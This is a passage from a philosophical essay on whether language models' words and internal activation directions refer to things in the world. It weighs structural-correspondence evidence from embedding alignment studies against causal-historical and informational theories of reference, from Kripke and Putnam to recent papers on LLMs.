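where f is the assignment and D is the distance in kilometres. None of the other five assignments satisfies this equation, because the three distances all differ. If Mill were equally far from both other towns, and v equally far from u and w, we could swap Harbour and Abbey and the distances would still match.

Exactly one assignment fits the distances here, but only because we have already decided that the vectors stand for these three towns and that distance between vectors corresponds to distance in kilometres.

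### Colours, places and dates

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes early evidence that language models contain such correspondences. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave three models trained on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system of coordinates in which similar-looking colours lie close together. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant under two methods of analysis.

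Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for places and dates in the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models using linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of activations. The probes could recover the location of a landmark or the date of an event mentioned in a prompt. Activity along certain directions also followed the order in which events happened.

Researchers train a probe on activations paired with the correct coordinates, so they supply the assignment of activations to places. The result shows that a correspondence exists, but not that matching structure alone would be enough to identify it. A linear probe would do equally well on a map turned upside down, because its weights can compensate for the rotation. It would fail on a map with the place names shuffled, at least when tested on places it had not trained on, so a probe could not find this correspondence in just any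 set of vectors.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

A harder test is to withhold the assignment and try to recover it from structure alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text encoders, networks that turn a whole text into one vector, its embedding. Different encoders generally put the same text at unrelated points. Their method, vec2vec, was trained on a million embeddings from each of two encoders. The two sets came from different texts, so there were no matched pairs to learn from.

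Vec2vec trains networks to translate embeddings from one space to the other through a shared space. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translation networks learn to produce embeddings that it classifies as real. They also learn to return an embedding to roughly where it began when they translate it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings.

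Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the embedding nearest to the translated one, out of 8,192 in the other space, came from the same text. For encoders built on different base networks, it came from the same text 82% to 100% of the time, compared with almost never when the embeddings weren't translated. Three of the encoders shared a base network, and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so the high scores for those pairs are not evidence that structure can recover an assignment. When Jha and colleagues removed the requirement that translation preserve similarities, accuracy on one pair fell from 91% to zero.

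Vec2vec worked less well on texts unlike those it was trained on. On medical records, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% when the encoders had different base networks. Training was also unstable, so the published figures come from the best of several attempts. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) measured the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to a translation than the right one does. Averaged over ten pairs of text encoders, this share was 41% for vec2vec, compared with 50% for random matching. Two simpler methods reduced it to 0.03% or less.

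The geometry of two text encoders' embeddings can determine an almost unique mapping between them, although vec2vec often fails to find it. But this mapping only connects embeddings of texts to other embeddings of texts. Lewis's complaint about translation into Markerese also applies to it, because even a perfect translation between two embedding spaces does not determine what the vectors in either space refer to.

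### Matching images to words

Images are a step closer to the things themselves. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, took ten kinds of thing, including cats, dogs and airplanes. They averaged an image encoder's embeddings of many pictures of each kind, and a text encoder's embeddings of several phrases for it. Let X hold the distances between the ten picture averages and Y the distances between the ten phrase averages. The best matching is the permutation π that minimises

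Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ(i)π(j))²

The sum runs over all pairs i, j. With DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, the best permutation correctly matched up to 80% of the kinds in one collection of pictures and 100% in another. Random matching would get 10% right.

This is good evidence that structure can select a mapping, but assignments that are nearly as good can be mostly wrong. In one comparison, random assignments had an average mismatch of 1.81. One standard algorithm reduced this to 0.55 but matched only 38% of the kinds correctly. The best assignments had a mismatch of 0.32 and matched every kind correctly.

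Matching also worked for some sets of up to about 40 kinds, though accuracy generally fell as the sets grew. The researchers had used the correct matching to choose kinds whose distances already agreed, so accuracy would probably be lower for an arbitrary set. They add that symmetrical patterns can make the answer ambiguous, and that a concept such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart among pictures.

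Some of the agreement may not depend on learned concepts. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, agreement between the two sets of distances fell steadily. The same happened with untrained image networks and even with raw pixels, though the agreement was weaker to begin with. The researchers suggest that pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green of the landscapes behind many animals.

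By October 2026 researchers could align individual images and captions, not just averages. The GeoWarP method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* sorts the images and the captions into 30 clusters each and matches the clusters by their geometry. Starting from this rough match, it alternates between matching images with captions and rotating one space onto the other. The training texts include none of the images' own captions.

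A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *From Pairwise to Collective*. Their method, ConsensusAlign, combines the embeddings from seven image encoders run on the same pictures, does the same for three text encoders run on the same captions, and then aligns the two combined spaces. It works better because the combined spaces resemble each other more than those of any single pair of encoders. The table compares these methods on a standard collection of captioned photographs. It also includes mini-vec2vec, a simpler successor to vec2vec, and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

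| Method | Image–caption pairs in training | Wrong captions ranked above the right one, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 500 |
| mini-vec2vec | None | 223 |
| GeoWarP | None | 154 |
| ConsensusAlign | None | 10 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.6 |

Structure can therefore bring an image close to the right caption without identifying which caption is right. ConsensusAlign also named only 19.6% of images correctly, on average, across ten standard collections. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports better results with a small text encoder, including 86% on the ten kinds in the collection where blind matching had reached 80%. A model trained to predict the next token in the same texts failed, so the kind of training matters as well as the text.

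The same paper proves that the averages, variances and covariances of unpaired data can't determine how to rotate one space onto the other, but the geometry of a finite world can. For example, many arrangements of the three towns have the same average position and spread, but only one assignment fits all the distances.

Yin and colleagues point out that the score these methods maximise can be high even when the matches are wrong. With GeoWarP, similarity between two spaces predicted success, but the usual measures of similarity require known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. Yin and colleagues can detect failures by checking whether other pairs of encoders support the same matches, but encoders could agree on a wrong answer, as networks with the same reasoning shortcut can.

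### Where pictures and words differ

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared geometry as they grow. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, the mapping between images and words should become more exact in later models.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that differences between pictures and words will remain. In one of their examples, two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96 in an image encoder, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. The captions had a similarity of only 0.44 in a text encoder, because one was about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the captions scored 0.97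 and the images −0.06.

They also prove that a linear map can carry every concept's vector in one space to its counterpart in the other only if every weighted sum of vectors that is zero in the first space is also zero in the second. For example, if "zebra" minus "horse" minus "stripes" is zero for pictures, it must be zero for words. To test this, they took 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" and collected pictures for the 746 concepts involved. They checked whether simple arithmetic on three of the vectors gave a point with the fourth among its ten nearest neighbours. It did more than 75% of the time for every text encoder and less than 45% of the time for every image encoder.

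These results are compatible with GeoWarP's success, because a rotation can put most images near suitable captions even though no linear map preserves every concept. But Gideoni and colleagues attribute the differences to what pictures and words record, so larger models may not remove them.

The evidence on convergence is also mixed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, after calibration, overall similarity between image and language models did not increase with model size, although agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that measured agreement falls as the amount of data grows, and that the earlier trend of stronger language models agreeing more with vision models does not hold for recent language models. It adds that a photograph can have many captions and a caption can fit many photographs. In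 that case, there is no unique mapping of images to captions to recover.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman published a more basic objection in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it contains the right number of things.

We can pair the vector u with a kettle, v with a violin and w with the planet Mars, and define the "gap" between two of these objects as ten times the distance between their vectors. The gaps are then 30, 40 and 50, so the vectors correspond to these objects just as well as they do to the towns. We could do the same with any other three objects in any order. The bare claim that some relation in the world matches the vectors therefore requires only that the world contain at least three things. Russell conceded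 the point in a letter to Newman.

Like Putnam's permutations, this trick changes the relation along with the objects. The experiments on colours, places and images avoid it because the researchers chose the relations in advance instead of inventing one to fit. But a theory of reference still has to explain what makes distance in kilometres, rather than the gap, the relevant relation for the network itself and not only for the researchers who chose it.

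### Whether a system uses the correspondence

Most philosophers who defend the structural view reply that a correspondence contributes to reference only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system succeeds at some task because its internal structure matches the structure of the things. In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells are most active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short path to a goal, and it finds better routes when the connections match the layout of the places more closely. On this view, a match between the connections and a set of kettles and violins would not contribute to reference, because none of the rat's tasks depends on it.

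Williams divides this condition into two questions about language models. The first is whether the model's processing responds to the relation. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and their shades happened to mirror something outside the brain, the shades would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is whether the match explains the model's success. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

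Some evidence suggests that models respond to relations between vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when a model was naming capitals, some layers added a vector that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. Colour words may have mirrored colours in Abdou's models only because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways. The models' success might then depend on patterns in text, with the match to colours a side effect. If text mirrored the world perfectly, we could not tell the two explanations apart, but text does not always mirror the world. Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the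 capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja".

The answer also depends on what counts as success, which Williams determines from a model's training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since that is what people would write. Developers also train many models on people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that truth influenced which answers this training reinforced, so these models have the task of giving appropriate and true answers and would fail by answering "Warsaw".

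This is plausible for facts raters know, but raters who had not heard about Kraków would also reward "Warsaw". Ratings depend on what raters believe, so they favour the truth only where those beliefs are accurate or easy to check. Ratings are therefore a weaker reason to attribute a truth-seeking task on questions the raters could not answer themselves.

Williams leaves open the possibility that a model trained on prediction refers to the world. Such a model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write, including people who get them wrong. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the model's vectors to fit either the real capitals or the usual word pairs more closely. If fitting the real capitals improves performance more, the model was using the match with the world. Performance means how probable the outputs are for a model trained only on prediction,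 and how appropriate and true they are for one trained on ratings.

Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment. They used a probe to estimate where a city's coordinates should place a model's activations, then moved the activations away from that point. The models became significantly worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that the study scored answers against geographical fact, although the models were trained only to predict text. The study also did not test the competing match with patterns of words. The result is evidence that the spatial structure affects the models' answers, but it leaves open whether they use a map of the world or a map-like pattern in text.

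The same condition limits what the alignment experiments show about reference. GeoWarP's algorithm uses the match between images and captions, but the image and text encoders do not. They were trained separately, and each runs without the other.

### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) gives relations a larger role in reference itself and objects to picturing reference as a hook that joins one word to one thing. On this account, "Paris" refers through a referential profile, an organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences, contrasts and corrections that speakers use to keep track of the city. Speakers' profiles differ, but they overlap enough for people to correct someone who calls Paris the capital of Germany, or to notice that a conversation is about Paris, Texas.

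Rhee proposes that language models can inherit part of such a profile. Paris affects the people who live in it, visit it and govern it, and these people write about it. Their writing becomes training data, which shapes the model's weights. At each step of training, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score and a probability p(v). The loss, which training reduces, changes with that score at the rate

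p(v) − 1 if v is the token that came next, and p(v) if it is not.

Training raises the score of the actual next token and lowers the scores of the others. Over many sentences, the model learns to distinguish contexts where "France" is a good continuation from those where "Texas" is. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on the people who wrote the text.

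Rhee's main evidence comes from interventions. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature responds to a name made of several tokens, and increasing its activity steers the model towards talking about the bridge. Rhee also cites work on "knowledge neurons" in BERT, whose activity affects whether the model completes statements of a particular fact. Rhee takes this as evidence that a relation, such as the one between Paris and France, can stay the same when the wording changes.

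These experiments answer Williams's question about processing by showing that the items affect what the model writes, but they do not show that success depends on a match with the bridge rather than with text about it. A direction that tracked only how people write about the bridge could steer the output in the same way. Anthropic's finding that the feature also responds to pictures of the bridge is stronger evidence on this point, because a picture need not contain text about it.

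Profiles help to explain how a model can use "Paris" for the French city in one sentence and the one in Texas in the next. They are less successful at explaining what makes the referent Paris. Rhee defines a profile as something through which an expression can be directed at an entity, so the definition already assumes the relation that needs explaining. If we describe the profile only by its internal relations, Newman's objection returns. Rhee accepts that relational structure is no substitute for a connection to the world, and relies on the causal chain from the city through its inhabitants and their writing to the model. This chain connects the profile to Paris more than the profile's structure does.

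## Reference through causal history

Rhee's account relies on a causal chain that runs from Paris through people's writing to the model. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made such chains central to the theory of reference around 1970. They argued against the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it.

### Green lemons and unknown physicists

Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, points out that a green lemon is still a lemon, even if it never turns yellow, and that a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. These examples count against the traditional view that the meaning of "lemon" is a list of properties, such as yellow peel and a tart taste. On that view, every lemon has all of these properties by definition, and anything that has them all is a lemon.

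One repair is to define a lemon as a member of a natural kind whose normal members are yellow and tart. A natural kind is a class whose members are alike because of some underlying nature, such as their genetic make-up. This definition allows for green lemons. But if a gas in the atmosphere turned all lemons blue, no kind would fit the definition, even though lemons would still exist. Putnam therefore tried widening the definition to include kinds whose normal members people once believed to be yellow and tart. But if the only oranges people knew long ago had been a few freaks that looked and tasted like lemons, and people had taken them to be normal members of their kind, the new definition would count all oranges as lemons.

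Putnam concluded that definitions work for perhaps three hundred words like "bachelor" and fail for most others. Katz's semantic markers have the same weakness, because a marker for yellow in the entry for "lemon" would make all lemons yellow by definition. Putnam proposed that speakers instead associate "lemon" with a stereotype, a simplified description of a normal lemon that may be false. The stereotype does not determine what the word applies to. Suppose some colonists on a distant planet remember only that aluminium is a light metal that makes durable pans and doesn't rust. For all they know, the same is true of molybdenum. They have a supply of each and guess wrongly which is which. From then on, "aluminium" means molybdenum in their community, although their stereotype is the same as ours.

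Kripke argued for a similar conclusion about names in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. People who know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist still refer to him when they use his name, even though that description fits many others. A description can also fit the wrong person. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had found the proof and that Gödel had stolen it. People who say "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would still be referring to Gödel rather than Schmidt, so their claim would be false.

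### From a first naming to later speakers

*Making AI Intelligible* sets out Kripke's alternative, in which someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. A speaker at the end of an unbroken chain of such uses refers to the thing that was first named, whatever the speaker believes about it.

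In 1975 Putnam added an example about kinds. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water" and drew the same inferences. But "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Since the liquids also stand in matching relations to rivers and taps, neither inferential role nor structure explains the difference. Putnam's explanation is that each community had been dealing with a different liquid. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that things outside speakers' heads help determine what their words refer to.

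Speakers can also rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech says something false if they point at an elm and say "This is a beech". The word "beech" still refers to beeches, because ordinary speakers use it for whatever tree the experts call by that name.

A chain of use does not always preserve reference. In an example by the philosopher Gareth Evans, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the man who left, but it comes to refer to the newcomer as the villagers get more and more of their information from him. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it.

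It is also hard to say what a first naming attaches a word to. Suppose someone introduced the word "tiger" by pointing at a tiger. That animal was also a cat, a mammal and a striped thing. All normal tigers are, so pointing at more of them would not have settled which kind the word named. This is called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker named the animal as a tiger or as a mammal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny answered in *Language and Reality* (1987) that the person doing the naming must have some category in mind. Their answer brings back part of the description that causal theories were meant to replace, although only the first speakers need to have it.

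### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument against meaning in text-trained models does not rely on causal history. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it finds patterns so well that it learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

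The octopus can manage small talk, and it can reply with praise when the islander describes building a coconut catapult. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a learner who receives only the expressions cannot learn that relation.

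Language models now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the bear example no longer works as a prediction about behaviour. That doesn't settle whether their words refer, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth would give the same advice about water while referring to different substances. But Bender and Koller's argument concerns what a system can learn, and the octopus might have sent a word that refers to coconuts without having learned anything about them.

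### Words that arrive with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) develops this possibility with an example. Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message after reading it in a one-sentence article, which is all he knows about Giuseppe Peano. The ants haven't said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

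Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke differs from the ants because his word "Peano" goes back through other people's uses to Peano. Experience and knowledge can't explain the difference, since Luke has never met Peano and his one substantial belief about him is false. A model trained on the same article receives the word with the same history. They therefore reject the claim that models receive only form, because the models' inputs are "forms with particular histories of referential use".

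Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model's use of "Peano" continues the chain in the right way, and they count models' humanlike conversation as some evidence that it does. They consider two conditions that a model might fail. The first is drawing the inferences that other speakers draw, but models learn connections between words best. The second is having the right intentions. Luke doesn't need to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that person is Gödel. He may need an implicit intention to use the word as his community does, which is a kind of intention we readily attribute to small children. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such intentions.

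Their last example is Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Izzy learns to converse, and most people would probably accept that Izzy's use of the name "Peano" refers to Peano. The example is a good reply to the objection that models have no senses. It is less helpful on the question of intentions, because Izzy is human and presumably has them.

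In a preprint of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen also allow that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave what its words refer to quite indeterminate. For example, British and American writers use "robin" for different species, and a model learns from both.

### Ostertag on water and oxygen

In his 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag points out that Kripke did not think history was enough to fix reference, since each person who picks up a name must also intend to preserve its reference. Ostertag calls the view that history is enough without these intentions "naive externalism", and argues that it can't explain reference even in people.

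Ostertag's argument starts from a theory of explanation. To explain why something happened rather than something else, we have to identify a difference between the two. For example, only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a late complication. But if John had untreated syphilis and José didn't, that difference explains why John has paresis and José does not. In the same way, history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth never encountered XYZ. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen, so both were present throughout the word's history. This problem has the same form as the qua problem. Ostertag considers several ways to find a difference.

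| Proposed difference between H₂O and oxygen | Objection |
|---|---|
| Uses of "water" trace back to H₂O | They trace back to oxygen too |
| Chemists, to whom others defer, say "water" when H₂O is present | Oxygen is present on the same occasions |
| Chemists say "water" only when pure H₂O is present | They also ask for glasses of drinking water |
| Chemists do so in scientific communication | Even there, how pure the water must be depends on the experiment, and other speakers would need some way to defer to just these uses |

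This refutes the claim that history alone explains reference, but it does not show that models are worse off than people. When people say "water", they refer to H₂O, so something besides history must exclude oxygen, perhaps the category that early speakers had in mind. If those speakers fixed what the word refers to, later users can inherit its reference without fixing it again, and a model might too.

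Kripke's requirement is a bigger problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, because it applies to every link in the chain, including the model. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers. He notes that Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued that reference does not require such deference.

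### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism more broadly. They begin by granting the argument for proper names and natural kind terms, but object that it covers few other words. Nobody can follow the history of "democracy" or "love" back to an object. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom they mean, and a model has no obvious location. They add that models often process units that aren't words. For example, GPT-4 receives "motionlessness" as "motion" and "lessness", and the second piece has no history of use. This last point is weak, since a telegraph sends a name one letter at a time and the message still contains the name.

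By the end of the paper, however, Baggio and Murphy deny that any of a model's words refer. They follow the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people, rather than words, refer. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, but a reader of Luke's message assumes that somebody meant something by it. They argue that people can refer because they have mental structures that mediate between language and the world, which models lack.

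They also imagine a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. It might be as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, but they think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree. The trails have no history of use, so Mandelkern and Linzen's argument gives no reason to think that this model's "Peano" refers to anyone. The example shows that fluency is not enough for reference, but it doesn't count against the view that words refer through their history of use.

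Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to call a model's statements true or false, so they suggest that a model's summary of physics papers can be about electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. On their view, the summary is about whatever the same text would be about if a person had written it. But a person's text is about electrons partly because of how scientists have used the word "electron", so this proposal seems to need the same history. The remaining dispute is whether to call the inherited relation "reference" when no speaker has the usual intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen had already separated these questions, and did not claim that the model itself refers.

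### Training in place of naming

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a different way to apply externalism in *Making AI Intelligible*. They think existing theories describe how humans happen to refer and must be restated in more general terms to apply to machines. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk. It has never pointed at anything and has no intention to use words as others do. But people labelled its training cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training rewarded it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this process serves as an act of naming, so the output "high risk" stands for being high risk.

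The qua problem takes a new form here. If the programmer mislabelled three applicants, it is unclear whether training attached the output to being high risk or to being either high risk or one of those three. The scoring method also matters. Under one standard method, the Brier score, raising the network's confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% increases the penalty by less than 2%. Under another, log loss, it increases the penalty by half. Networks trained on the same labels with different scoring methods can therefore make different mistakes. One network's output might best fit "high risk", and the other's "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk".

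*Making AI Intelligible* recommends choosing whichever of these interpretations gives the system's users the most knowledge. The choice can then depend on how many speculators apply for loans and whether the bank lends to them. This rule is workable for reading a program's output, but under it a change in the bank's policy could change what the output refers to even if the network stays the same.

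### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how far a word can inherit its reference without intentions. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name on a photocopy of the page also refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into a faulty copier by accident. They call the copy's reference derivative. A name can therefore keep its reference after passing through a machine that has no intentions, although in this case a person wrote the original sentence.

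A new sentence needs more than copied words to be meaningful. A program that picked single words at random from human texts might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word would refer but that the string would not be a meaningful sentence. A program that replaced the name in a human sentence could produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original. They think language models similarly preserve the intelligibility of their training text, and that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

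This account has trouble with names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before. A harder case would be a model drawing a new picture with typed characters and naming its parts. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but did not test it.

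They look for a human whose intentions could give the new name its referent.

- People who rate a model's answers influence its behaviour, but models without such training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- A model's creators may intend its words to have their usual meanings, as a thermometer's maker intends its numbers to be temperatures. But it would be odd if the same model produced meaningful text only when its creators had built it as a chatbot.
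- The user may intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the same prompt could come from a random generator, and they think the name would still refer.
- Readers can interpret the name, but they can interpret marks made by the wind too.

Lederman and Mahowald instead prefer the explanation that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence.

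The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kripke allowed people to name things by description. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" already have histories, and together with the other details they can pick out Robespierre. The only new step is the decision to attach a name to the description, and the user requested that in the actual experiment. The argument for the model's own intentions therefore depends on the randomly generated prompt, where a critic could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

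### From a model's words to its features

These arguments all concern the words a model outputs. Whether a direction in its activations refers to canaries is a separate question. The output "canary" could refer to canaries because of the word's history, even if the direction labelled "canary" responded only to the word's spelling. Cappelen and Dever treat explicit output as the simpler case and leave the content of internal states for later work.

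For an output word, the argument from history is as follows.

1. People who wrote "canary" in the training texts referred to canaries, because of the word's history.
2. The model outputs "canary" because those people used the word.
3. A use of a word that comes from earlier uses in this way keeps their reference.
4. The model's word "canary" therefore refers to canaries.

If we consider a direction instead of the output word, the claim about the people who wrote the texts is unaffected, because it doesn't mention the model. The causal claim also still holds, since training would not have produced the direction without texts of this kind. But causal dependence alone does little to establish reference. A photocopier's page counter depends on the pages copied, but it doesn't refer to Shakespeare after the machine copies his biography. The pattern of electric charge on the copier's drum is a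 better candidate, because it has the shape of the name and produces the next printed copy. An intervention might show that a direction plays a similar role in producing the word "canary". But if the charge pattern inherits a referent, it does so as a copy of the word, and a direction is not a copy of a word in that sense.

The argument fails at the claim that a later use keeps the reference of earlier ones. "Canary" in a training text and "canary" in the output are uses of the same word, but nobody ever used the direction to refer to anything, so it has no earlier uses whose reference it could keep. The direction may not even correspond to a single word. The "Byzantine Empire" feature, for example, responds to passages in three languages that have no word in common. The word "canary" also has several histories, because people use it for a shade of yellow and for a trial release of software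 as well as for the bird. We would have to examine what a direction does to find out which of these histories it is connected to.

Adding the conditions that externalists place on speakers doesn't help explain what a direction refers to. If a model implicitly intends to use words as its community does, that intention concerns words, not directions. Ornithologists can correct a model that calls a goldfinch a canary, but no community uses the direction, so nobody can correct its use against a shared practice. The qua problem is also worse for a direction. Texts about canaries are also about birds and pets, and while established usage rules out these broader kinds as the referent of the word "canary", it doesn't rule them out for the direction. Luke can refer to Peano, but nobody would infer from this that a particular neuron in Luke's brain stands for Peano.

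A researcher could try to supply the missing first naming by declaring that the direction stands for canaries. This would only give people a code, as when people at a dinner table declare that a pepper pot stands for a ship. The researcher could make the same declaration about a direction that responded to taxis.

Evans's idea of a dominant source is more promising, because it does not require a word. Later philosophers developed it into a theory of mental files, clusters of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. A file refers to the dominant source of its information, even if much of that information is false. *Making AI Intelligible* applies this theory to the data that SmartCredit holds on an applicant. If a feature similarly brought together what a model had learned from texts about canaries, it might refer to canaries as the source of that information. But researchers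 would have to establish from the model's processing, not its training history, that the feature works like a file. Cappelen and Dever also think that interpreters' interests partly determine which source counts as dominant, so even a feature that worked like a file might not refer to canaries independently of the people studying it.

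## Reference through perception, information and function

A history of naming does not explain what a direction in a network refers to. Another group of theories starts from what an internal item responds to and how it affects the system's behavior. For example, a robot's CANARY token might respond to canaries and make the robot fetch birdseed.

### Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a program's symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition is a string of unfamiliar characters, and looking those up leads to more strings. A person who speaks another language might still make progress as a codebreaker does, by guessing what people are likely to write about. In Harnad's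 harder case, the learner has no first language and can find out which strings go with which, but the dictionary never connects the string for "horse" to a horse. Harnad thought that a program containing only symbols is in the same position.

Harnad's solution relies on the senses. Light from a horse produces a pattern in the system's sensors, and the system forms a likeness of that pattern, which Harnad called an iconic representation. Comparing these likenesses shows whether two things look similar, but not what kind of thing either is. The system then tries to sort things and learns from feedback to form a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else it has to sort. The symbol "horse" is the name of this learned category. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the categories and a symbolic program could combine their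 names. Once the system has connected "horse" and "stripes" to categories, it can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and recognise the first zebra it sees.

Most words can therefore be connected to things through definitions. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, estimates that around 1,000 cannot, and he and his colleagues found that this many are enough to define the rest of a dictionary. This resembles the hope behind sense decomposition, except that the 1,000 are ordinary words and something outside the dictionary connects them to things.

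A detector that has learned to recognise horses will also respond to some things that are not horses. A theory of reference has to explain why these responses are mistakes rather than correct responses to a category wider than "horse".

### Information and the fox at dusk

Suppose a cat's brain has a state, DOG, that makes the cat climb the nearest tree. Dogs activate it, and so do foxes at dusk, when the cat can see little more than an outline. To say that the cat mistakes the foxes for dogs, we need a reason to think DOG means "dog" rather than "dog or fox at dusk", since the second meaning would make the cat right every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the second meaning joins two conditions with "or".

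The problem is hardest for informational theories, which hold that a state represents what it carries information about, much as smoke carries information about fire. Suppose the cat sees an animal on 100 occasions: 40 dogs, 10 foxes at dusk and 50 hens. DOG is active for every dog and fox and for none of the hens. A standard measure of shared information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, applies to neural networks, is:

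I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

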